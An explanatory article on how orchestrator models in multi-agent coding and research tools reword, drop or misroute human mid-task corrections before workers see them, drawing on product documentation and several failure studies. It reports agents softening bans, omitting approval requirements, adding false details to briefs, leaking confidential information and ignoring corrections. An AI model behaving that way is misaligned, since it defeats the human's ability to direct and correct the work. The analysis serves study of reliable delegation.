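# Distortion of human corrections when orchestrator models rewrite them for worker models

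## How a human correction reaches a worker model

Many AI systems that take on long jobs, such as programming or research, run several language models together. One model, the orchestrator, talks to the human. It divides the job into subtasks and writes a set of instructions, called a brief, for each worker model. Each worker carries out its subtask and reports back. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use this arrangement, and their workers are called "sub-agents".

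When people change their minds or spot a mistake while the work is under way, they tell the orchestrator, because that is the model they are talking to. A worker that is already running usually receives only what the orchestrator writes to it afterwards, which can weaken, change or leave out some of the human's words. Anyone who builds or uses such a system has a practical reason to ask how often this happens and whether workers would do better with the human's own words.

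### What a worker starts with

A language model works from the text in its context window, which can hold only a limited amount at a time. The orchestrator's window holds the conversation with the human. Designers deliberately give each worker a separate window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a developer who is building a new feature and needs to know how an existing service handles logins. Finding out means reading many files that the main job will never need again. A worker can read them in its own window and return only the answer. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models delegate, adds that several workers can run at the same time, whereas a single model works through its subtasks in sequence.

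According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code as of late November 2026, an ordinary worker starts with a fresh context window, without the conversation history or the files that the orchestrator has read. Claude, the model that acts as orchestrator, writes the worker a brief that summarises the task. A user can choose a worker by typing its name after an @ sign, but the full message still goes to Claude, which writes the brief. In its guide for developers who build their own applications on the same software, Anthropic describes the brief as the only content that passes from the parent conversation to an ordinary worker, and advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions in it.

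Claude Code also loads into the window a system prompt (standing instructions for that type of worker), a snapshot of the state of the code repository, and the project's CLAUDE.md files, where users keep lasting rules. Most workers therefore receive rules saved in CLAUDE.md directly, but they receive a rule typed into the conversation only if the orchestrator includes it in the brief. Two built-in workers, Explore and Plan, do not load the CLAUDE.md files. If one of them needs a rule, such as "ignore the vendor/ directory", Anthropic tells users to restate it when they ask Claude to delegate, but the orchestrator still has to pass it on.

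Claude Code also has forks, which are workers that start with a copy of the whole conversation so far. By default, Claude can start one on its own initiative. A fork has the original words of any correction the human sent before it started. Later corrections have to be sent to it as messages, as with any other worker.

It is less clear how much of the conversation a Codex worker receives. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the official Codex page as it stood in June 2026, covers the sandbox and approval settings that a worker inherits (the limits on what it may do without asking) but not this. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user compared two machines with the same set-up. The first had started 360 workers from a long-running conversation, and the second had started 352 from a new session. The first used 2.6 times as much of its allowance.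 Another user then had Codex search its own source code and reported the likely cause: by default, a new worker inherits the conversation that its parent has retained, apart from items such as reasoning and tool-call records.

According to the changelog of Trellis, a third-party tool that supplies instructions to coding agents, the default is the same, except that the worker also sees the orchestrator's earlier commands to start workers. Some workers then applied to themselves a rule about waiting for workers to finish, and got stuck. Trellis now instructs the orchestrator to start every Codex worker with no history.

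Neither account is a statement by OpenAI, and they disagree about what Codex filters out. Still, they make it fairly likely that a Codex worker on default settings starts with many more of the human's own words than an ordinary Claude Code worker does. A given installation may not keep that default, because full histories cost money and can confuse the worker. An inherited history also has the same limit as a fork: nothing in either account suggests that the worker's copy is updated with later messages.

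### Corrections, and how often people make them

A correction is a human message, sent after work has begun, that changes what the system should do or how it may do it. Corrections are harder to relay than the initial request, which the orchestrator has in full before it writes any brief. By the time a correction arrives, workers already have half-finished edits and briefs that it may contradict. A worker may notice a gap if the orchestrator omits part of the initial request, but if the orchestrator omits part of a correction, the worker still has the old instruction, which looks complete. Corrections also depend heavily on earlier context, so a worker that never saw the first option cannot interpret "Not that one."

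*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of what people write to coding agents in ordinary use. It contains logs from open-source developers who agreed to publish them, covering almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 code repositories, with over 229,000 human prompts. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The researchers used a language model, which they had checked against human labels, to sort the prompts into corrections, rejections, failure reports and prompts without pushback. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in a further 4.5%.

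Baumann and colleagues also classified whole sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the output in detail. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, made up only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. This suggests that a typical correction changes how the agent pursues the goal, not the goal itself. Many such corrections will be side constraints, which are instructions that limit how a task may be done without changing its goal, such as "leave the database alone".

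The 45.7% figure measures pushback, not corrections as defined above. A user who reports that the build still fails may only want more of the same work. A user can also add a new restriction without complaining, which a labeller could reasonably count as no pushback. The developers in the sample are also early adopters who opted in to public logging.

Claude Code delegated at least one task to a worker in 48% of its sessions, so pushback and delegation are both routine in the same tool. That does not establish how often a correction arrives while a worker is running, or what the worker then sees. Benchmarks of delegation do not necessarily fill this gap. Ding and colleagues ran all their experiments without human intervention after the initial request, so their results concern how well an orchestrator initially assigns work.

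### Queued messages and interruptions

Timing matters more for a correction than for a first request because the worker may already be doing the wrong thing. A steering message waits in a queue until the model finishes what it is doing. An interruption stops the current turn (the work between an input and the model's final reply to it).

OpenAI separates messaging a worker from interrupting it in the multi-agent feature of its API, which is a different product from Codex. The orchestrator can use `send_message` to queue a message for an existing worker without starting a new turn, `interrupt_agent` to halt a worker's active turn without deleting its context, and `followup_task` to assign more work and start or resume a turn. The human does not call these actions directly, so a correction depends on the orchestrator choosing the right one. If it queues a correction for an idle worker, the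 worker won't act on it until something else starts a turn. If it interrupts a worker without sending a message, the worker stops without learning what was wrong and may continue the same edit when it resumes.

In Claude Code, the user can bypass the orchestrator by opening a running worker's transcript and messaging that worker directly, in their own words. The worker normally reads the message once the work it is waiting on has finished. A keyboard shortcut lets the worker read it sooner by moving that work to the background, if it can be moved, where it keeps running. A worker can therefore read "stop" promptly while a script it launched is still running. The user can also stop the worker itself, and Claude Code then refuses any message from Claude to that worker until the user resumes it or its row leaves the screen. According to OpenAI, Codex users can switch to a worker's thread to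 inspect it, and can ask Codex to steer or stop a running worker. Those requests to steer or stop a worker go through the orchestrator.

When a user messages a worker directly, the orchestrator doesn't reword the correction, but this works for only one worker at a time. The user also has to know which workers are running and which of them need the correction, and most people delegate to avoid keeping track of this.

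### One correction from start to finish

The following example is invented. A developer has asked for an overhaul of the orders module in an online shop's software. The orchestrator has started three workers. One is rewriting the module's functions, one is repairing its tests, and one is updating the rest of the program to match, including the billing code. The developer notices that the names of public functions are changing, and writes to the orchestrator:

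> Stop changing the public API. Fix the tests inside the module, and ask me before touching billing.

The public API is the set of functions that other programs rely on, so renaming one breaks software the developer may not control.

The orchestrator first has to interpret the message. "Fix the tests inside the module" could mean fixing the tests stored in the module's folder, or getting the tests to pass by editing only code inside the module. The developer also did not say whether the renamed functions should get their old names back. The orchestrator can ask about these points or pick an answer itself. If it picks one, the worker will see the result but cannot tell that the orchestrator made a choice.

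The orchestrator then has to decide which workers the correction concerns. The word "stop" is meant for the worker that is renaming functions. The billing clause matters most to the worker updating the rest of the program. The worker repairing tests needs the sentence about tests, but it also needs the ban, since changing a function is sometimes the quickest way to make its test pass. Workers that haven't started yet will need the ban too. The orchestrator therefore fails to relay the correction if it sends the message only to the test worker, even if the copy is exact.

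The orchestrator chooses what to send each worker. It can forward the human's text unchanged, paraphrase it, or compress it and mix it with other instructions. It can also re-plan, turning the correction into a new division of subtasks without passing on any version of the message.

Finally, the worker reads the message alongside its existing brief and acts. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code worker treats messages from the agent that launched it, including mid-task corrections, as normal task direction. The worker therefore follows the orchestrator's version of a correction just as readily when it is inaccurate. Claude Code workers can also start their own workers, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. Each transfer of a message from one model to another is a hop, and at each hop the sending model decides again what the correction means, who should receive it and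 how to word it.

Suppose that the orchestrator compresses the correction and sends this brief to its workers:

> Focus on the failing tests, avoid unnecessary API changes and be careful with billing.

At a glance this looks fine. All three subjects are there. A comparison of the parts looks worse.

| Part of the correction | The human's message | The orchestrator's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop the API changes now in progress; fix tests; ask about billing | Work on tests; limit API changes; take care with billing |
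| Forbidden or discouraged | API changes forbidden | API changes discouraged |
| Scope | The public API; tests "inside the module" | Any API; any failing test |
| Duration | No end stated, so until the human lifts it | No end stated, but only for workers that receive this brief |
| Exceptions | None | API changes that the worker finds necessary |
| Approval | The human must agree before any billing change | None |
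| Reason | None given | None given |
| Who said it | The human | Nobody named, so apparently the orchestrator |

The most damaging word in the brief is "unnecessary", because it turns a ban into a preference and lets the worker decide something the human had already decided. A worker halfway through renaming a function has good reason to think finishing the job is necessary, since half the program now uses the new name.

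The approval rule also lost its meaning when "Ask me before touching billing" became "Be careful with billing." The original required a worker about to edit billing code to ask first and wait for an answer. The rewrite only gives advice about style, so a worker can follow it fully by editing the code carefully, without asking anyone.

The rewritten instruction omits the order to stop. The human used "stop" to signal that something was going wrong at that moment. "Avoid" reads like general guidance for future work, so a worker in the middle of a rename has no reason to apply it to what it is doing now.

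The brief is stricter than the human's correction in one respect. By dropping the word "public", the orchestrator extended its mild discouragement to internal functions, which the human had left the workers free to change. A cautious worker might avoid a harmless internal fix as a result. Even within one sentence, an orchestrator can distort a correction in several ways. It can weaken an instruction, drop part of it, widen or narrow its scope, or add a condition that the human never set. It can also leave the wording intact but send it to the wrong worker or send it too late.

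The developer in the example gave no reason for the correction, so the orchestrator had none to lose. If the developer had added "because the mobile app calls these functions", the reason would have helped a worker with questions the developer did not foresee, such as whether it may change the order in which a function returns its results. Reasons are easy to cut when shortening a message, because the instruction still makes sense without them.

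If the orchestrator copied "ask me before touching billing" into a brief without saying who said it, the worker could take "me" to mean the orchestrator and seek its approval instead of the developer's. In Claude Code, forks are the only workers with the tool for asking the user questions, so an ordinary worker cannot follow the developer's sentence as written. For the rule to work, someone has to turn it into an instruction the worker can follow, such as to leave the billing code alone, report back, and wait until the orchestrator has asked the human. Conveying this correction accurately therefore requires rewriting it or at least adding to it.

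### When the orchestrator re-plans

Now suppose that the orchestrator reads the developer's message and, instead of sending the workers a paraphrase, stops all three and draws up a new plan with two subtasks. It gives one new worker the brief "Make the failing tests in the orders module pass" and another the brief "Update the rest of the program to match the module's current functions."

Both briefs are sensible responses to the correction, but they lose most of it. The worker on the tests isn't told that API changes are banned, so if a test would pass with one more argument to a public function, it will probably add the argument. The second brief treats the renamed functions as settled, although the human objected to them. It also sends a worker into the billing code, which is part of the rest of the program, without anyone asking the developer. Someone who checked the briefs for garbled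 wording would find none, because the orchestrator didn't quote the correction.

Bans and approval rules are at particular risk here, plausibly because a plan is a list of things to do. The orchestrator can turn "Fix the tests" into one item on the list, but "Do not change the public API" applies to every item, so the orchestrator has to copy it into every brief, including those it writes an hour later. It can only do so if the correction is still in its context window, and the correction may be lost once the orchestrator has replaced its history with a summary.

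The re-planning case also shows the difference between retention and compliance. Retention is whether the rewritten text keeps the meaning of an instruction, and compliance is whether the model that reads that text does what the instruction requires. The new briefs omit the API ban, but the worker on the tests may happen to fix them without changing a public function, and the developer would never learn that the ban was missing. A worker can also receive the full ban and break it, so a study that measures only retention or only compliance can miss a failure in the other.

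Re-planning is sometimes the better choice. An orchestrator could respond to the same message by stopping the worker that renames functions, creating no further subtasks that involve the public API, and giving any worker near the billing code read-only tools. That would probably protect the developer better than a faithful quotation, because it depends less on how a worker weighs a sentence. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, makes the same distinction for project files, where an instruction is a preference and a permission rule is a control. In Claude Code, a user's deny rules apply to workers as well as to the main conversation. When a background worker's action needs permission, the prompt appears in the user's main session, labeled with the worker's name, and no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. If an edit to the billing folder triggered such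 a prompt, the developer would see it even if the orchestrator had briefed the worker carelessly.

This works for billing because billing code usually sits in files that a rule can specify. The public API is harder to protect this way because a public function's declaration is normally in the same file as the code that implements it, and the worker has to edit that file to fix the tests. A rule about files cannot allow changes to the implementation while blocking changes to the declaration, so unless the developer has a tool that checks for API changes, that part of the correction has to reach the worker in words.

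## What failure taxonomies of multi-agent systems record

The logs of failing multi-agent systems seem a good place to learn how often the wording of a correction gets lost before it reaches the worker. Several groups have sorted the failures in such logs into taxonomies, which are lists of defined failure types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which later studies take as their starting point. One of its 14 types, "information withholding", accounts for 0.85% of failures in the October 2025 version of the paper.

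The figure doesn't show that orchestrators almost never leave out anything important, mainly because of what data the researchers collected and how they labelled it.

### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

A trace is the full log of one run, including the messages between the models. The researchers began with more than 150 traces from five open-source systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with models in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent has a planner that directs workers to search, edit and run code. A system built on the AppWorld benchmark has a supervisor and one worker for each everyday service, such as e-mail or music. The researchers ran AG2, a general framework, on mathematics problems.

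Six expert annotators each spent over 20 hours reading the traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines. They started without a list of categories, wrote down what went wrong, and merged or split failure types until new traces added nothing new.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the list in the same way. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They scored only 0.24 on the first five traces, so they rewrote the definitions. They then scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of five. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of those two scores, so it seems to be based on ten traces.

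Reading thousands of lines per run doesn't scale, so the researchers had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, label the rest of the traces, using a prompt with the definitions and some examples. The October version covers 1,642 traces. o1's kappa against the human labels was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and humans had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. These results are decent for common failures, but the test used only the last five human-labelled traces. Withholding makes up under 1% of failures and may not have occurred in those five, so almost nothing is known about how well o1 recognises it.

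### Where a distorted correction could end up

MAST has no type for an instruction that one model alters while relaying it. Six of its 14 types could still cover a correction that went wrong between the human and the finished work. The table shows how each of the six would apply to the invented developer's correction about the public API and billing. The percentages in the table are from an earlier version of the paper, which used just over 200 traces.

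| MAST type | What it covers | How the developer's correction could fall under it | Share of failures, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed task specification | The system breaks a constraint or requirement of the task | The finished code has a changed public API | 10.98% |
| Lost conversation history | Recent messages drop out and a model returns to an earlier state | The orchestrator loses the correction and resumes the old plan | 3.33% |
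| Failure to ask for clarification | A model acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | A worker guesses which API changes count as "unnecessary" | 11.65% |
| Task derailment | Work drifts away from its objective | The worker on the tests starts redesigning the module | 7.15% |
| Information withholding | A model doesn't share something that could affect another model's decisions | The orchestrator leaves the billing rule out of the brief | 1.66% |
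| Ignored input | A model disregards what another model told it | A worker reads the ban and renames a function anyway | 0.17% |

Only withholding directly describes an orchestrator that knows something and leaves it out. Ignored input, by contrast, is a failure of compliance.

Cemri and colleagues place failure to ask, derailment, withholding and ignored input in a category called "inter-agent misalignment", which made up 36.94% of failures in the earlier version. The largest type in the category, at 13.98%, is a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its own actions. This needn't involve a second model, so the 36.94% shouldn't be read as the share of failures due to bad communication.

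### What the 0.85% counts

The paper illustrates withholding with a run of the AppWorld system. In that system, the supervisor holds the user's details, including login credentials, and the workers have to get them from it. The worker for the phone service had found out what format the username needed but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login attempts kept failing, and the task failed.

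In that run, a fact about a piece of software didn't get from the worker to the orchestrator, whereas a human correction passes from the orchestrator to the worker and expresses what a person wants. The run also fits two failure types, since the worker withheld the format and the orchestrator failed to ask for it.

MAST's percentages are shares of all recorded failures, and in the earlier version the 14 figures add up to 100. If systems began repeating steps more often, the share for withholding would fall even if orchestrators left out as much as before. Calculating a rate of distortion would require counting the instructions that orchestrators relayed and how many of those they changed, and MAST has neither count.

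The paper's two versions show how much the figures depend on which runs are included. Withholding fell from 1.66% to 0.85%, and failure to ask fell from 11.65% to 6.80%. The list of failure types stayed the same, but the collection of traces grew about eightfold and its make-up changed. For example, the later version reports on 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Of the almost 1,900 failure labels from those runs, only two were for withholding and 36 for failure to ask. Runs like these lower both shares, so the new mix is a likelier explanation for the drops than any improvement in how models share information. Ignored input was more common, at about 5% of the labels in those 400 runs, compared with 0.17% in the earlier version.

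A more basic limit is that the runs gave the systems no corrections to distort. The researchers gave each system a benchmark task, such as fixing a bug or writing a chess program, and let it work alone. No set-up in the paper has a person sending messages partway through, and the paper distinguishes its subject, autonomous execution, from research on communication between humans and agents. The 1,642 traces therefore probably contain no mid-task human corrections. MAST is evidence about how systems handle initial requests and facts that models discover while working.

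The closest thing to a correction in the paper is a repeated experiment with ChatDev. The researchers asked for a standard version of Wordle, a word-guessing game with a new five-letter word each day, and ChatDev wrote a program that used a small fixed list of words. When they tried again with an explicit instruction not to use a fixed word bank, ChatDev produced another fixed list and some new errors. But the researchers included that instruction in the second run's initial request, so no model had to relay it to a worker in the middle of a task.

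The Wordle case also shows that a label can leave it unclear where an instruction failed. In ChatDev, several models discuss the job in pairs before the program is finished. One of them may have dropped the clause about the word bank, or the programmer may have read it and written a fixed list anyway. Cemri and colleagues discuss the case as a failure to follow the specification, which is correct either way.

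An altered brief that reads well is even harder to spot. When the orchestrator in the invented example wrote "avoid unnecessary API changes", it did share something about the API. Someone reading the trace would see a sensible message and a worker that obeyed it. If the API ended up broken, the labeller might choose disobeyed specification or derailment, and if the tests passed, it might not record a failure.

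Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can come from withholding, ignored input, a long context or poor context management. They also warn that an automated labeller may confuse failure types with similar symptoms. Studies of rewritten search requests and of omissions from orchestrators' prompts avoid this problem by comparing the original text with the rewritten version.

Withholding was rare, but when the researchers compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, it appeared only in the failed ones. They class it among the errors most likely to make a task fail. The evidence is thin, though, because the reported rates of 5.0% and 5.6% of failed runs appear to represent one run in 20 and one in 18.

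### Would a better message format help?

One remedy for instructions that change as they pass between models is to fix the form of the messages, for example with separate fields for bans and approvals. Cemri and colleagues include standardised communication protocols in their list of remedies because models mostly exchange free text, which is ambiguous. But they argue in the October version that protocols alone will not be enough. They see many failures as problems of organisation, like those of a company whose capable employees work within a bad structure.

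The phone example gives their view some support. A message format with a field for login requirements would have helped only if the worker had realised that the supervisor needed to know them, or if the format had required the worker to fill in the field.

Their experiments are a weaker test than they may appear. ChatDev started with a success rate of 25.0% on 32 small programming tasks. The researchers had noticed that one model sometimes ended a discussion before the pair had dealt with all the constraints, so they rewrote the role descriptions to let only the senior role end a conversation, and gave the reviewing role more specific checks. Success rose by 9.4 percentage points. In a second experiment, they changed the order of work so that ChatDev could revise the program until the model playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews. Success rose by 15.6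 points over the starting level.

Those gains amount to three and five more successes on 32 tasks. Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, rose much less, from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new roles and to 91.5% with the new order of work. In AG2, a clearer prompt with a verification step raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about five points, but a new division of roles made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4.

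Neither ChatDev experiment introduced a message protocol, so they can't show whether one would be enough. They show that changing the system can help without a better model, though these two changes left most of the 32 tasks unsolved. HyperAgent is a little more relevant because its planner already writes to its workers in a fixed format, with one field for background and one for the request. It still failed often, mainly through repeated steps and faulty verification, but isolating the format's effect would require testing the same system with free-text messages.

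The second ChatDev experiment may be the more useful one to follow up for corrections. A final check against the human's own words could catch a violation of a ban even if the orchestrator had softened the ban in the brief. The experiment's check compared the program with the reviews instead, so this is still a guess.

### When models correct each other

Corrections do occur in debates between models, where each participant can point out another's mistake. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2026) built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. They mostly used groups of three, five or seven models. Each model first answered a question alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise its answer over several rounds. The models were all open-weight, ranging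 from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-OSS-120B, and are much weaker than the models behind current coding tools.

In a standard debate, nobody rewords a correction before the other models see it, so the study bears on what happens after a correction is delivered faithfully. In 62.1% of the failed debates, the models kept a flawed reading of the question after a correction or a competing reading appeared. These include 697 debates, about 22% of the total, in which the models ignored a correction or took it up too weakly to change the outcome. In a separate category, the researchers counted 494 debates in which a useful warning, contradiction or test result had no effect.

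Poor information sharing, the closest match to MAST's withholding, appeared in only 29 debates (0.9%). The debate format shows each model's answer and explanation to all the others, so a model has few chances to withhold anything. Such a low count may reflect how a system passes messages more than how careful its models are.

The large numbers should be discounted somewhat too. Pitre and colleagues selected debates that ended in a wrong answer, so whenever an agent offered the right answer, the group must have failed to use it. Their comparison with 500 successful debates helps address this selection effect. Persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of comparable failed ones. But the labelling model's prompt for the failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong, whereas for the successful ones the model wasn't told the outcome. The researchers therefore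 interpret only the large gaps.

They labelled failures more carefully than a single pass by a model would allow, and their automatic labels matched human ones fairly well on a sample of failed debates. Models that were simply given whole debates to label did poorly and unevenly, especially on the finer types. MAST's labels come from a model, o1, that reads whole traces. The taxonomy and models were different from MAST's, so this doesn't show that o1's labels are wrong, but it is another reason not to rely on a figure as small as 0.85%.

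In some runs, a supervisor reviewed the answers, asked questions and gave guidance. A supervisor is more like an orchestrator than a silent moderator is, but having one made no detectable difference to how often models ignored corrections.

As the study shows, a model can have the exact words in its context window and carry on as before, so verbatim forwarding may not solve the problem by itself. But the rates don't transfer to human corrections. A model should weigh a peer's objection before giving way, because the objection may be wrong, whereas a developer who bans API changes has already made the decision. A worker might well obey that ban more reliably than it would accept another model's argument about a medical question. Pitre and colleagues also say that their corpus doesn't fully cover software-development agents or long jobs in which models work mainly through files and tools, which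 is where many mid-task corrections occur.

### Teams in which each agent has private information

A worker that knows only what is in its messages is in a very different position from a participant in an open debate. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied a setup closer to the worker's, using recent models. They recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. Each agent had an isolated workspace, with documents and credentials that the other agents couldn't see, and could communicate with the others only by message. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in Codex, and Grok 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor.

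Unlike an orchestrator and its workers, each agent acted for a different principal (the person or organisation whose instructions it follows). Some teams shared a goal, such as preparing a legal document, while others negotiated against each other. The agents got their principals' instructions at the start, so this is evidence about standing instructions and initial tasks.

One of the 20 failure types in this taxonomy, "scope distortion", almost exactly describes what the orchestrator did when it reduced the developer's billing rule to "be careful with billing". Scope distortion occurs when an agent that delegates work omits, changes or broadens a constraint it was supposed to pass on, such as a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or an approval requirement. The paper describes such changes as frequent but gives no count of them and includes no transcript of one.

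Shekkizhar and colleagues also matched each of their failure types to the closest one in MAST. They matched scope distortion to disobeyed task specification, which accounted for 10.98% of failures in MAST's earlier version, rather than to information withholding. So even researchers looking for altered constraints would expect to find them under disobeyed task specification. It is unknown how much of that 10.98% involves a constraint that one model changed while passing it to another.

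In a transcript from a customer-service scenario, a coordinator handling a request for a special discount asked the legal agent whether there was a ruling. It received an approval with conditions, including a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed the ruling to the agent in charge of customer records, and the final records failed the check for those terms.

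This looks like a clear case of withholding. The researchers classify it as "delegation without integration", for which the nearest MAST type they give is ignored input. The conditions came from another agent, so the case is only analogous to a human correction. But it does show a current model, Claude, obtaining a binding limit on request and then failing to relay it.

This taxonomy has a separate type for timing errors, which has no equivalent in MAST. It covers cases where an agent is wrong about when an approval, a revocation or a policy takes effect relative to an irreversible action. For example, a human's "stop" is a revocation. If an orchestrator forwards it word for word just after a worker has published the renamed functions, comparing the human's message with the forwarded one would show no problem.

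The wording of the task strongly influenced whether agents contacted each other. They tended to write to a colleague when the task named the documents that the colleague held, and often wrote to nobody when it didn't, even with a directory of colleagues available. Something similar could happen with corrections. An orchestrator may be more likely to notify the billing worker if the human mentions billing than if it has to work out which workers a general ban affects.

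Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that success scores can hide broken side constraints. In a dispute over service credits, the supplier's agent revealed the cause of an incident despite instructions to keep it confidential. The two sides then filed matching agreements for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the result.

The researchers relied partly on automated tagging, with human checks where feasible, and they claim to show which failures occur, but not how often. However, they found no case in any of their runs of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. A worker has even less reason to question how its orchestrator words a correction, because the correction arrives as an instruction rather than a claim.

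## Search requests changed by the orchestrator

Comparing a user's request with the orchestrator's brief can show where an instruction changed, which MAST's labels often can't. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for web searches, as part of a wider test of whether delegation makes answers more accurate. The study covers initial requests for facts, and no user sends a correction.

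### How the experiment worked

Each request asked for several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. In principle, such requests suit delegation because a worker can look up one book without the results of the search for another.

The researchers gave the same requests to four set-ups:

- **No tools:** one model answers from memory.
- **Single agent:** one model searches the web and opens pages itself.
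- **Forced delegation:** an orchestrator splits up the request and has to send every part to a worker.
- **Optional delegation:** the orchestrator may answer a part itself if it thinks it knows the answer.

The orchestrator couldn't search under either kind of delegation. Each worker saw only its brief and some standing instructions, and returned only its final answer. The orchestrator and its workers always ran on the same model, so the losses can't come from using a weaker model for the workers. The workers also weren't short of searches overall. For a request with five items, the single agent could make 10 searches, while the workers could make 20, two in each of 10 calls.

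The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. All four came out in 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

There were four datasets. The task in Books was to find the publication years of five popular titles, and in Nobel, the ages at which laureates received their prizes. In GDP, it was to find the growth rates of four countries in a given year, and in Products, the launch years of four products that had won a design award.

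The researchers divided each dataset by the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. The older facts are from 2014 to 2019, or from 2021 for products, and the newer ones are from 2025 or 2026. This matters because an orchestrator's memory can influence a search even when it doesn't answer from memory. The orchestrator may know who wrote an older book and put the author's name in the brief, but it can only guess the author of a newer one. For GDP, the two halves use the same groups of countries, so the requests differ only in the year.

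### Where delegation lost accuracy and where it helped

The table shows the average accuracy across all models and datasets, where 1 would mean that every answer was correct.

| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On older facts, forced delegation did as well as the single agent. On newer facts it fell nine points behind.

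Four models, four datasets and two periods give 32 comparisons. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of them, better in 10 and equally well in one. Optional delegation did worse in 22, better in seven and equally well in three. Some of these differences mean little, either because they are small (Claude's accuracy on older books fell from 0.85 to 0.83) or because they rest on few requests (the newer half of Nobel has only 12).

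One of the 16 comparisons on newer facts also accounts for more than a third of the nine-point average gap. On the newer GDP questions, GPT-5 fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation, while Claude and Qwen each gained about five points.

Qwen also did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, gaining 25 points on newer products, and Claude's score rose from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products. Forced delegation prevented some of the mistakes that orchestrators made when they answered from memory, which they did for 21% of items when delegation was optional. For example, gpt-oss answered from memory that the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out in 2021 and named the wrong author, but it gave the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate.

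Delegation therefore causes losses mainly on facts that the orchestrator couldn't have known, so it's worth looking at what the orchestrators wrote about those facts.

### How a novel became a song

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez that shares its title with an older song by the band Lord Huron. When a user's request included the novel, GPT-5 told a worker to find the release year of the song instead. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel the user meant. Checking the answer against the worker's brief would not have revealed the error.

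The user's request for the "release year" of each title made this mistake easier. The user apparently didn't specify that the titles were books, since the researchers counted the word "novel" in a brief as added information. The orchestrator's standing instructions also required each subproblem to be self-contained. That is sensible when workers see nothing else, but it encourages the orchestrator to fill gaps in the request.

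Splitting up the request also removed a clue. The user had listed five titles together, and a worker that searched for all five might soon have noticed that the others were novels. This worker received only one title, with a confident statement that it was a song.

GPT-5 made a similar mistake with *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. It asked a worker for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that exact title. The novel came up three times in the worker's search results, but the worker followed the false detail in the brief and guessed 1913. GPT-5 gave the user that year as its final answer.

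The worker couldn't pause to check whether the user meant a film. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which workers can pause at any point to report uncertainties to the orchestrator, which can then revise their set-up. This might have corrected the *Calamity Club* search if the worker had flagged its brief as doubtful. It probably wouldn't have helped with *The Night We Met*, because the song exists and nothing would have prompted the worker to pause.

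### How often orchestrators added details

To count such changes, the researchers gave another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the user's request and the first brief for each book. They asked Luna to copy out any words in the brief that narrowed or changed which work was meant. For the single agent, Luna compared the request with the agent's first search query. The researchers checked Luna's judgements about repeated searches against human labels, but they report no such check for added details.

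The most common additions were the medium ("novel", "film") and the author. Orchestrators added more to their briefs than single agents added to their own searches. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 stated the medium in up to 98% of its briefs for older books.

These details were mostly right for older books and mostly wrong for newer ones. The next table shows the percentage of stated media that were correct.

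| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, newer books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, newer books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 63 | 93 | 6 |
| gpt-oss | 58 | 28 | 58 | 21 |
| Qwen | 82 | no figure | 69 | 22 |
| Claude | 99 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

When delegation was optional and GPT-5 stated a newer book's medium, it was right only 4% of the time. Orchestrators named authors for newer books less often, and were wrong every time they did.

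There were only 100 newer books, and the percentages leave out briefs that didn't state a medium, so some percentages may be based on just a few briefs. Delegation isn't the only cause of wrong guesses. Claude was always wrong about newer books as a single agent too, and gpt-oss was nearly as unreliable on its own as when delegating. Only GPT-5 shows a large gap between the two set-ups, possibly because a single agent that has just learned one title is a novel can assume the next one is too, whereas an orchestrator may write all its briefs before any results come back.

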